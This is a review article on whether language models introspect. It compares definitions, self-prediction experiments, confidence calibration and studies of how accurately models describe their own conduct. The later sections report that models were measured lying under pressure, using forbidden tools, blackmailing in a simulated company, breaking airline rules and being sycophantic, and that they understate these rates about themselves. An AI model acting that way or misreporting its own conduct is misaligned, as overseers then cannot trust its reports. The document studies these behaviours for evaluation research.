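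Li expects privileged access to be common because a model already computes in its own internal format, while an outside model must first learn to translate that format. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that if the advantage comes from the architecture, finding it does not show that the model has any special capacity to examine itself.

### Reacting to a state and representing it

Lindsey's last condition comes from a thought experiment. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". It replies, "I am thinking about love." The reply is accurate, and the stimulation caused it directly rather than through earlier text. But the model would naturally have begun with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then determined the next word. The model didn't need to register anything about its own state before finishing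 the sentence.

Lindsey therefore requires a metacognitive representation, an internal state that represents "a thought about love" rather than just love, and that exists before or while the model gives its report. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate such representations directly, but looks for indirect signs of them by asking questions whose answers the stimulated concept could not produce by itself. For example, if researchers ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, an impulse to say "love" does not produce the word "yes", so some further step has to turn the impulse into an answer.

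Singh and colleagues argue that a further step is not enough. They require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. Merely using an internal state does not qualify, since a language model uses its activations in everything it does. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is introspecting on that representation.

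They explain the difference by comparison with computer programs. Most programs simply calculate with the values they store, but a reflective program can also look up information about those values and respond to it. An ordinary billing program adds a price and a tax, while a reflective one could also look up that it holds a quantity named "tax", check its type and change its own behaviour accordingly. A language model certainly uses its activations in the ordinary way, but it is an open question whether it ever represents information about them, as a reflective program does with its values.

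Even accurate reports cannot settle whether a model represents its internal states as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length (norm) of an activation vector exceeds some threshold. If tampering reliably lengthened activations, the rule would detect it every time, and through a direct causal pathway. It would also output "yes" in response to Lindsey's question about unexpected thoughts. But the rule reacts only to length and does not represent the activation as part of the system's own processing.

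Singh and colleagues list evidence that would support second-order computation, but they offer no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from its usual cue by presenting long activations without tampering and tampering without long activations.

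Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend the less demanding reading in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Singh and colleagues had suggested that models which report tampering may only be detecting that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into an answer. Like Lindsey, they claim only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition. Singh's and Zou's groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model had introspected.

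| Definition | Accuracy | Causal link | Access that outsiders lack | Second-order representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Required | From state to description | Not required | Not required |
| Song and colleagues | More reliable than an outsider | No separate condition | Required, at equal or lower computational cost | Not required |
| Lindsey | Required | From state to description | No separate condition, but the link must not pass through the model's output | Required |
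| Li | Required | In both directions | Required, at equal resources | Not required |
| Singh and colleagues | No separate condition | From state to description | Required, against anyone who sees only the input | Required |

The temperature reports qualify as introspection only under Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The report on "love" also meets that definition, but it fails Lindsey's and Singh's. It could meet Li's if the causation also ran the other way and no second model did as well.

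The definitions also differ in what a description can be about. Li includes a model's behaviour as well as its mechanisms. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and would say that a model that correctly predicts its own responses has self-knowledge or a model of itself. Under Lindsey's definition, a model can pass many self-consistency tests without showing introspection.

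### The philosophical background

These disagreements follow older ones about people. On one view, the mind monitors its own states through an inner sense, much as it monitors its surroundings through sight. A related view replaces the inner sense with higher-order thoughts about those states. A rival view is that people infer their own beliefs and motives from behaviour and context, much as they infer other people's. Another, known as transparency, is that people answer questions about their own minds by considering the world. To tell whether they believe it will rain, for example, they consider the clouds rather than their own beliefs.

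Comșa and Shanahan take no stand on how people introspect, but their definition follows the inferential accounts, which hold that people learn about themselves by interpreting what they do. If that is right, a model that interprets its own sentence is doing something comparable, and their verdict on temperature is less strange than the thermometer comparison makes it seem. Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models have an inner sense or a related higher-order capacity. They grant that inferential introspection is easier to achieve, but argue that a phrase like "introspective awareness" leads readers to expect the stronger kind.

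In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova argues that the lightweight definition is too permissive even as an account of minimal introspection. She imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges from its style whether they felt anxious while writing. They may be right, and the anxiety may have caused the style, but they are interpreting a text and could do the same with a stranger's. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, whose definition is nearly as liberal, deny that scientists introspect when they apply a theory to data on their own behaviour. By that standard, the temperature case does not count as introspection.

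Zakharova connects this with a traditional claim about introspection, that a person who introspects a state cannot be mistaken about whose it is. On this view, people can misjudge whether they are hungry or just bored, but they cannot notice hunger through introspection and wonder whether it is their own. A model that judges temperature from a text can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because another system might have written the text. This objection supports Song and colleagues' position, since both depend on the evidence being public.

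Zakharova makes a more sweeping objection, that a chatbot has no subject to do the introspecting. Introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a chatbot's continuity consists largely of a written record that the system rereads at each step, perhaps on different machines. Comșa and Shanahan partly anticipate this by keeping the sentence and the judgement within a single response. Zakharova acknowledges that some people might accept a subject that lasts for only one pass through the network, and so does not rest the whole case on persistence. The objection is hard to test by experiment, because it would still apply to a model that met every condition in the table.

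Finally, Zakharova argues that monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A smart heating system tracks the temperature in every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone. Defenders of the lightweight view can reply that the heating system's states are not mental. But their definition does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the same mechanism could monitor mental and non-mental states. The heating system raises the same difficulty as the rule that reacts to long activations, since both reliably report an internal condition but neither seems to understand that the report is about itself.

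### Does second-order representation matter in practice?

Li deliberately does not require metacognition. Li allows that it may be necessary for introspection in some broader sense, but sees no obvious immediate benefit from it for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A doctor who uses the diagnostic model needs to know whether a suggestion influenced the diagnosis. A simple internal detector that reliably produced the right sentence would meet that need, whether or not it represented anything.

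The reply is persuasive as long as the detector keeps working. A detector tied to a cue fails when the cue occurs without the influence, or the influence without the cue. For instance, it might respond to any forceful suggestion, including those that left the diagnosis unchanged. Singh and colleagues' evidence for a genuine representation includes checks for this kind of failure. A tester can run those checks as further tests of accuracy, using new kinds of suggestion and new ways of influencing the model, without first deciding what makes one state a representation of another.

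## Can a model predict its own outputs better than an outsider can?

Privileged access is the easiest of these conditions to test experimentally. Researchers have a model predict something about its own answer to a prompt, have another predictor make the same prediction about that model, and then run the prompt and compare both predictions with the actual answer. This doesn't require interpreting the network's activations.

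### Training two models to predict one

Most later work builds on the design that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Looking Inward*. They call the model under test M1 and the outsider M2. For example, they ask M1 to suppose it had been given a list of animals to continue, and to name the second character of its response. They then give M1 the list in a separate context window, at a temperature of zero, and check the second character of what it writes. They also ask whether M1's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They always ask for a property of the answer, because a model could reproduce the answer itself just by ignoring the word "suppose". The models had to reply without written reasoning.

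Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve in this way by learning patterns from the examples, which an outsider could learn too. So the researchers trained the outsider, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap cannot be explained by one model being the better predictor overall. With more training data, GPT-4o's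 accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, still below Llama's 48.5%. GPT-3.5 was the exception, predicting itself only 0.8 points better than outsiders did.

The trained models also got better at predicting how their answers would vary, although the training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect self-predictor would then give "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On animal lists, Llama's average error against this standard fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. The error for a model trained on another model's behaviour fell only to 21.3.

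Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. This also changed how it answered other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, so the model was not just repeating a memorised self-description.

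The ability was narrow. Models did no better than a baseline that always guessed the most common reply when the property depended on a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, or coordination between copies of the same model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data.

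### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The network's earlier layers would compute "Fuji", just as they do when the model continues the sentence, and its later layers would extract the "u". This would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, since a model that computes its answer afresh uses its current parameters. It would also explain the failures on long outputs, because a film review takes hundreds of passes through the network and the model has to make its prediction in one.

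If this is the mechanism, the model may not need any knowledge of itself. It can treat the hypothetical as an ordinary two-step question, first finding the word that comes after "Mount" and then identifying that word's second letter. M1 beats M2 because the word M1 finds first is usually the one M1 would write. By contrast, a person who dislikes opera can predict that their review of one would be unkind without composing it in their head, because they know something general about their tastes. The models failed on questions that called for this kind of knowledge, and a model could not learn how often it does something across many situations by simulating one answer.

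The result is still not trivial, since untrained models could not do the task and GPT-3.5 barely learned it. A model can also learn something about its own values through simulation, for example by working out that it would choose the more profitable option, much as people do when they imagine themselves in a dilemma. Binder and colleagues define introspection as reporting what an outsider with M1's training data could not, and leave the mechanism open. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey counts this kind of self-prediction as self-modelling rather than introspection, and attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

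### Comparing a model with its near twins

GPT-4o may not be a fair outsider for Llama. The two models differ in their training data and design, so they often answer differently, and GPT-4o will often be wrong if it predicts Llama's answers from its own. A model with the same data and design as Llama would predict it much better. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it should win a comparison like Binder's even without special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore ask whether a model's statements fit its own behaviour better than similarity alone would predict.

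They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and did not fine-tune any of them. Some were near twins, versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points. The subject was language, where a model's own probabilities reveal its preferences. For two sentences that differ in one feature, such as a verb ending that makes only one of them grammatical, the direct measure is

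$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The second measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model a question about the sentences, such as which is better English, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the replies "1" and "2". The researchers then correlated each model's ΔMeta with every model's ΔDirect, including its own.

The models mostly picked the grammatical sentence on both measures, so they evidently understood the questions. But a model's stated judgements correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. They correlated about as well with the probabilities of near twins and other models in its family, and significantly worse only with those of the least similar models. After Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, a model matched itself less well than the trend across other pairs predicted. They found the same in a second experiment, in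 which models chose between two possible next words in texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to random strings of words.

Similarity is the right control, but it can also hide real self-knowledge. Suppose that model A's replies are its own preferences plus random noise, and that they correlate with its ΔDirect at $r$. If A's and B's preferences correlate at $s$, then A's replies correlate with B's preferences at

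$$r \times s$$

For A itself, $s$ is 1 and the correlation is $r$, which falls on the same line as the others. A noisy introspector would therefore show no advantage beyond what similarity predicts. If $r$ were 0.20 and a near twin had an $s$ of 0.95, the correlations would be 0.20 for A and 0.19 for the twin, so a tie with near twins is weak evidence against introspection. The finding that models fell below the line is stronger evidence, because it suggests that their replies drew on knowledge of English that many models share rather than on their own preferences.

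Binder and colleagues could reply that the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since their models also failed before training. Their best evidence is the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 more examples. The altered model's predictions matched its new answers better than they matched the answers it gave before the change, even though the two versions were so similar. However, self-simulation is enough to explain this result, and the experiment doesn't show whether a near twin could have predicted the new answers equally well. To find out, researchers could train a near twin of M1 to predict M1. If the twin did as well as M1, M1's advantage would come from the kind of network it is. Binder's study drew its pairs from GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama, none of which are near twins.

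### Four tasks without fine-tuning

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests newer off-the-shelf models. The π is a model's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability it gives to each possible next word $a$ after a text $s$. An operator $f$ takes the policy and a text and returns some fact about them, such as the second word of the reply. A model is "$f$-introspective" if it can compute $f(\pi, s)$ accurately without writing out any reasoning. Some operators concern the next few words, and others concern the outcome of a long response. Inverse operators take an output and return the input that probably caused it. Another class, for claims about mechanisms, also takes the network's parameters, but the researchers did not test these operators.

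| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Name a particular word of the reply it is about to give | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemma | Predict the probabilities it would give two actions after long reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of several paraphrased prompts led to its reply | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

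These scores need careful interpretation. A good clue works for any guesser, so Heads-Up scores are weak evidence of self-knowledge. For prompt reconstruction, the main text describes five candidate prompts but the appendix describes three, so chance is either 20% or 33%, and several models scored only 36–42%. The K-th word task includes predicting the first word, which a model can get right just by starting to answer.

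On average, the models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. It is weaker evidence than Binder's because the other models had no training on the model they were predicting. The comparison also does not control for similarity, so Song's objection applies.

For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for its immediate judgement, for a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning, and then for the reasoned conclusion. The prediction was closer to the conclusion than the immediate judgement was. However, they measured distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily, so a model that only became more cautious when asked to predict could also have scored better. In Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made the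 model spread its attention more evenly over the text. When they imposed this pattern on the immediate judgement, it accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. Asking for a prediction evidently changes how the model processes the dilemma, but this need not involve any knowledge of its own habits.

### Choices instead of statements

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids the problem of fluent self-descriptions by looking only at what models choose. This approach comes from research on animals, which cannot state their confidence but can decline a trial that seems too hard.

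In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and tries to maximise the team's score. A model with access to its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer. Ackerman first tested each model on the questions, then measured how well its earlier success predicted its decision to answer, controlling for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. Many models released in 2024 and 2025 showed a positive correlation, but none exceeded 0.3. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5 when the spread of the model's answer probabilities was used instead of its earlier success. Visible cues often affected the decision as much, and some misled the models. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above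 what the better player would have achieved alone.

In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without being shown that answer. To comply, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a control version, the model is told instead that its answer was lost in transmission. On both multiple-choice sets, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often in the game than in the control. Ackerman could not explain this difference by random choice, a preference for implausible options or added noise. The models seem to simulate themselves without having been fine-tuned to do so, though even the best ones changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

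The Delegate Game does not use a second model as an outsider. Topic and length capture only part of what makes a question hard for every model, so some of the correlation that remains after controlling for them may reflect shared difficulty rather than self-knowledge.

### Confidence as a self-description

When a model gives an answer and adds that it is 90% sure, it is also describing itself, because the number predicts how often it will be right. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.9, and a tester samples its answer to the question 20 times and finds 14 correct. The gap between 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. A tester who instead scores each answer separately gets the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

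$$\frac{14 \times (0.9 - 1)^2 + 6 \times (0.9 - 0)^2}{20} = 0.25$$

Of this, 0.04 is the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.7. The other 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the variation that remains for any model that is right 70% of the time. If the model had stated 0.7, it would have scored 0.21. However, with only twenty samples, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so 0.9 is only just outside it.

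More often, testers collect one answer to each of many questions. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, although that number would never distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

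A model can discriminate fairly well and still be far too confident. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It solved nine (10%) of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, against an average stated probability of 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems.

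Results on easier questions vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. A guesser who always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser. A model can also improve its Brier score by knowing more of the answers, so the score doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) separates the two by correlating confidence with correctness within each of six models, on a task about the ages of authors. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three others. The models' average confidence differed so much that a stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the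 answer was right.

Stated confidence also depends on things unrelated to whether the answer is correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a candidate answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the measure of confidence. The answers were identical, so the difference cannot reflect knowledge of whether they were right.

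### What an outsider can tell from the question

Even accurate confidence may reflect the question's difficulty rather than self-knowledge. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in its answer from the question's difficulty for a population of models. If a question is hard for nearly all models, an outsider can predict failure without knowing anything about the particular model.

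Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This tie is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have done as well. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. A small Qwen model trained on the records of eight models also predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes better than the same model trained on Llama's record alone, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.86.

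Shared difficulty can also hide a model's advantage in predicting its own outputs. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using the activations the question produces. Classifiers that used another model's activations mostly did as well as those that used the model's own. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Where one was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave predictions about 5% better on factual questions but no better in maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from retrieval, since each model has its own memory of facts.

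A classifier can find this information even if the model can't report it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that models report high confidence about famous people and things and lower confidence about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues point to a similar effect in people, who can seem to have insight into their own memory because something feels familiar. Among obscure subjects, where fame no longer predicted confidence, models were still slightly more confident about the facts they knew, and their knowledge explained about 2% of the variation in their confidence.

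## Are a model's statements about its conduct about that model?

A tester can check a model's prediction about one prompt by having the model answer that prompt. A statement such as "I would not give in to pressure" covers many situations, so the tester has to measure how often the model gives in. Sycophancy is a tendency of this kind, and Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own sycophancy no better than outsiders did. Other studies ask models directly about such tendencies and compare the answers with measured behaviour.

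### Questionnaires and published principles

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models trained to follow instructions two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's tendencies. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other covers self-control. The models then did tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people. In a test of risk-taking, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

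Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its sycophancy.

So a model's questionnaire scores don't predict its behaviour as a person's scores would. This is weaker evidence about whether the model's answers are true, because a model could be agreeable without being sycophantic and describe both traits correctly. Han and colleagues also analysed each model separately, so its scores could vary only with the prompt, the temperature and chance. If a model describes itself consistently, there is little variation in its scores to compare with its behaviour.

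Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and a model could learn these and repeat them about itself. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. A language model judged whether each response complied. When a developer's own model both answered and judged, 82% of responses complied for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Some failures came from the wording of the documents. Under OpenAI's document, models should give only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

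Ahmed and colleagues also tested models against other developers' documents, and Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's document more often than OpenAI's own models did. OpenAI's 76% compliance rate therefore doesn't show that its document describes anything specific to its models. A model's statements about itself could likewise match its behaviour without describing anything specific to that model. Neither study includes an outside baseline, a prediction of the model's behaviour made without consulting that model.

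### Predicting a model without asking it

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar supply that baseline in *Strangers to Themselves*. For example, they tested Llama 3.3 70B for sycophancy on 57 exam subjects, with 20 multiple-choice questions each. After the model answered a question, the user insisted that a different option was right. For each subject, they recorded the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers.

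They then describe the situation to Llama, without the questions, and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama answers 0 for every subject. Next they show it the exact questions, including the user's objection, and average its predictions within each subject. These averages correlate with the measured rates at 0.20. Finally, they use the average rate at which other models gave in on each subject to predict Llama's rates. This average correlates with Llama's measured rates at 0.37, making it a better predictor than either set of Llama's own answers.

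Blandfort and Pawar repeated this with nine evaluations, 15 prediction methods and 12 model entries. The entries are six small or mid-sized models and three frontier ones, each of the latter run with and without written reasoning. Besides sycophancy, the evaluations cover:

- accuracy on the exam questions
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
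- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists
- handing that customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar acts in a simulated company

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of an evaluation, such as exam subjects. It measures whether a model predicts higher rates in the conditions where it misbehaves more, but not whether it predicts the right overall level. A model that truthfully answered "30%" for every subject would score zero, so the researchers check the overall level separately.

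Measurement noise limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach. Suppose that a model's true rates average 30% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between subjects. Measuring each rate on 20 questions adds random error of about the same size, so only half the variance in the measured rates is real. A predictor that knew every true rate would then correlate with the measured ones at

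$$\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$$

Blandfort and Pawar estimate this noise ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation. They discard combinations where the ceiling is below about 0.71 or the behaviour never varies.

| What the predictor is given | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
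| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | No model | 0.53 |

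Giving the model more information improves its predictions, but asking about the model itself does not. Even when the model is given the exact questions, a typical self-prediction reaches only 27% of its noise ceiling. The researchers wrote down their main claims before they scored the final test data, and the claim that predictions are no worse when the question isn't about the model itself held up.

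The 0.35 for other models overstates their advantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of the errors in each. It is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. With the exact questions, a model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, the first number should be clearly higher. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar flaw, since Claude may be better at reading records. When six models each read the records of all six, they predicted their own behaviour no better than the others' (0.24 against 0.25).

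The question about "AI agents in general" is a control only if models don't answer it by imagining their own response, and there is some evidence that they do. When the researchers showed models the exact exam questions and asked how accurate another, named model would be, the answers fitted the answering model's own accuracy better than the named model's. A tie between the two wordings is therefore weak evidence on its own, because both answers could contain information about the model. If they did, both should fit the model's own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but that advantage was tiny under either wording. Rewriting the test description in the third person, so that "you" appeared only in the final question or not at all, made no difference.

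### How much there is to know

As with the near twins in Song, Mahowald and Hu's study, a tie proves little when two models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of each behaviour is specific to one model. If a model's measured rates correlate with the average of the others at $r_{\text{pool}}$, and the noise ceiling is $c$, the model-specific share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

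For example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 0.44. This share is an upper bound on what a model could report, because there may be stable differences between models that no model can describe.

The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even a model that knew its own accuracy perfectly would give answers that fitted most other models too, so the absence of an advantage there is little evidence against self-knowledge. For breaking the airline's rules the share is about 0.97, so the answers of a model with real self-knowledge should fit its own behaviour clearly better than that of other models. No model's answers did, and self-predictions from the exact opening of the task correlated with behaviour at only 0.11.

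However, the airline test provides only seven conditions per model in the final data, and the model sees only the opening of an interaction that can take 40 steps. Failure on this test could reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation. Demographic bias is a better test, with a share of 0.76, 33 conditions and a single yes-or-no decision to predict. Models shown the exact questions scored 0.26 on it, whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

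After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, self-predictions of demographic bias still correlated with the model's own rates at 0.15 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.26). Self-knowledge could explain this, but so could a careful reading of the questions that picked up information not reflected in the other models' average.

The scores are also low partly because the behaviour depends heavily on details of the situation. The researchers had another model write scenarios like those in each evaluation, then measured what the model under test did in them. The results correlated with the original rates at only 0.14, even though this method involves no self-description. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where the new scenarios scored 0.56, higher than any way of asking the model to describe itself.

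### A bias in the model's favour

Models usually give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when given only a description. Demographic bias scores, which have no flattering direction, showed no clear shift. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test data, so it is less reliable than the claims they fixed in advance.

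The bias was largest where the behaviour sounded worst. Every model predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool, and these predictions were on average 42 points below the measured rates. Describing the test in more detail could make a model more likely to deny the behaviour. On the exam that rewarded wrong answers, a small Gemini model at first predicted that it would take the points 75% of the time. Once the description made clear that this meant choosing an answer it believed was wrong, its prediction fell to 0%.

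One explanation is that models interpret "would you" as a question about policy. When only the subject of the final question changed, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. A model may be stating a rule ("I would not") when asked about itself, but estimating a frequency when asked about AI agents. The rule could be a sincere account of how the model should behave but a poor prediction of what it will do.

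Models might also know how often they engage in a behaviour and hide it. To test this, the researchers used a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave a model a list of behaviours, with or without the sensitive one, and asked only how many it would engage in. The difference between the two counts estimates the rate of the sensitive behaviour without the model having to admit to it openly. On four evaluations, these estimates had no correlation with behaviour. A slangy prompt that called the behaviour normal got useful answers about forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick, with a correlation of about 0.47, but it failed on the other models. Concealment may therefore explain some denials, but the list method gave no general sign of hidden self-knowledge.

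Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, reduces the understatement but doesn't make their predictions more accurate. Given only a description, models' predictions about themselves were wrong by 25 points on average, and their predictions about AI agents by 27. On the exam that rewarded wrong answers, their predictions about themselves were nearly right on average, while those about AI agents were 31 points too high. A developer who adjusted every self-description upwards would therefore sometimes make it less accurate.

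*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap in the same direction using games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the good of others. The models appeared to care more about other people and the environment in tasks designed to draw out their preferences than they did in the games. The study modelled mistakes in decision-making separately from preferences, since a player can care about others and still choose badly.

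### Larger models and further training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models describe themselves better than smaller ones. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the six smaller models on four text evaluations. The frontier models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and they had to drop their stronger claim that any gain was below 0.05. Across all 12 entries, models that did better on the exam questions tended to describe themselves more accurately, but the trend was not statistically significant.

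With the exact questions, the frontier models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own. This suggests that any improvement comes from knowing more about AI assistants rather than from more self-knowledge. Two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never took the harmful action in the blackmail evaluation, so "I would not" was true of them there. A correlation cannot measure this accuracy because their rate of harmful action was always zero, and a correlation requires variation.

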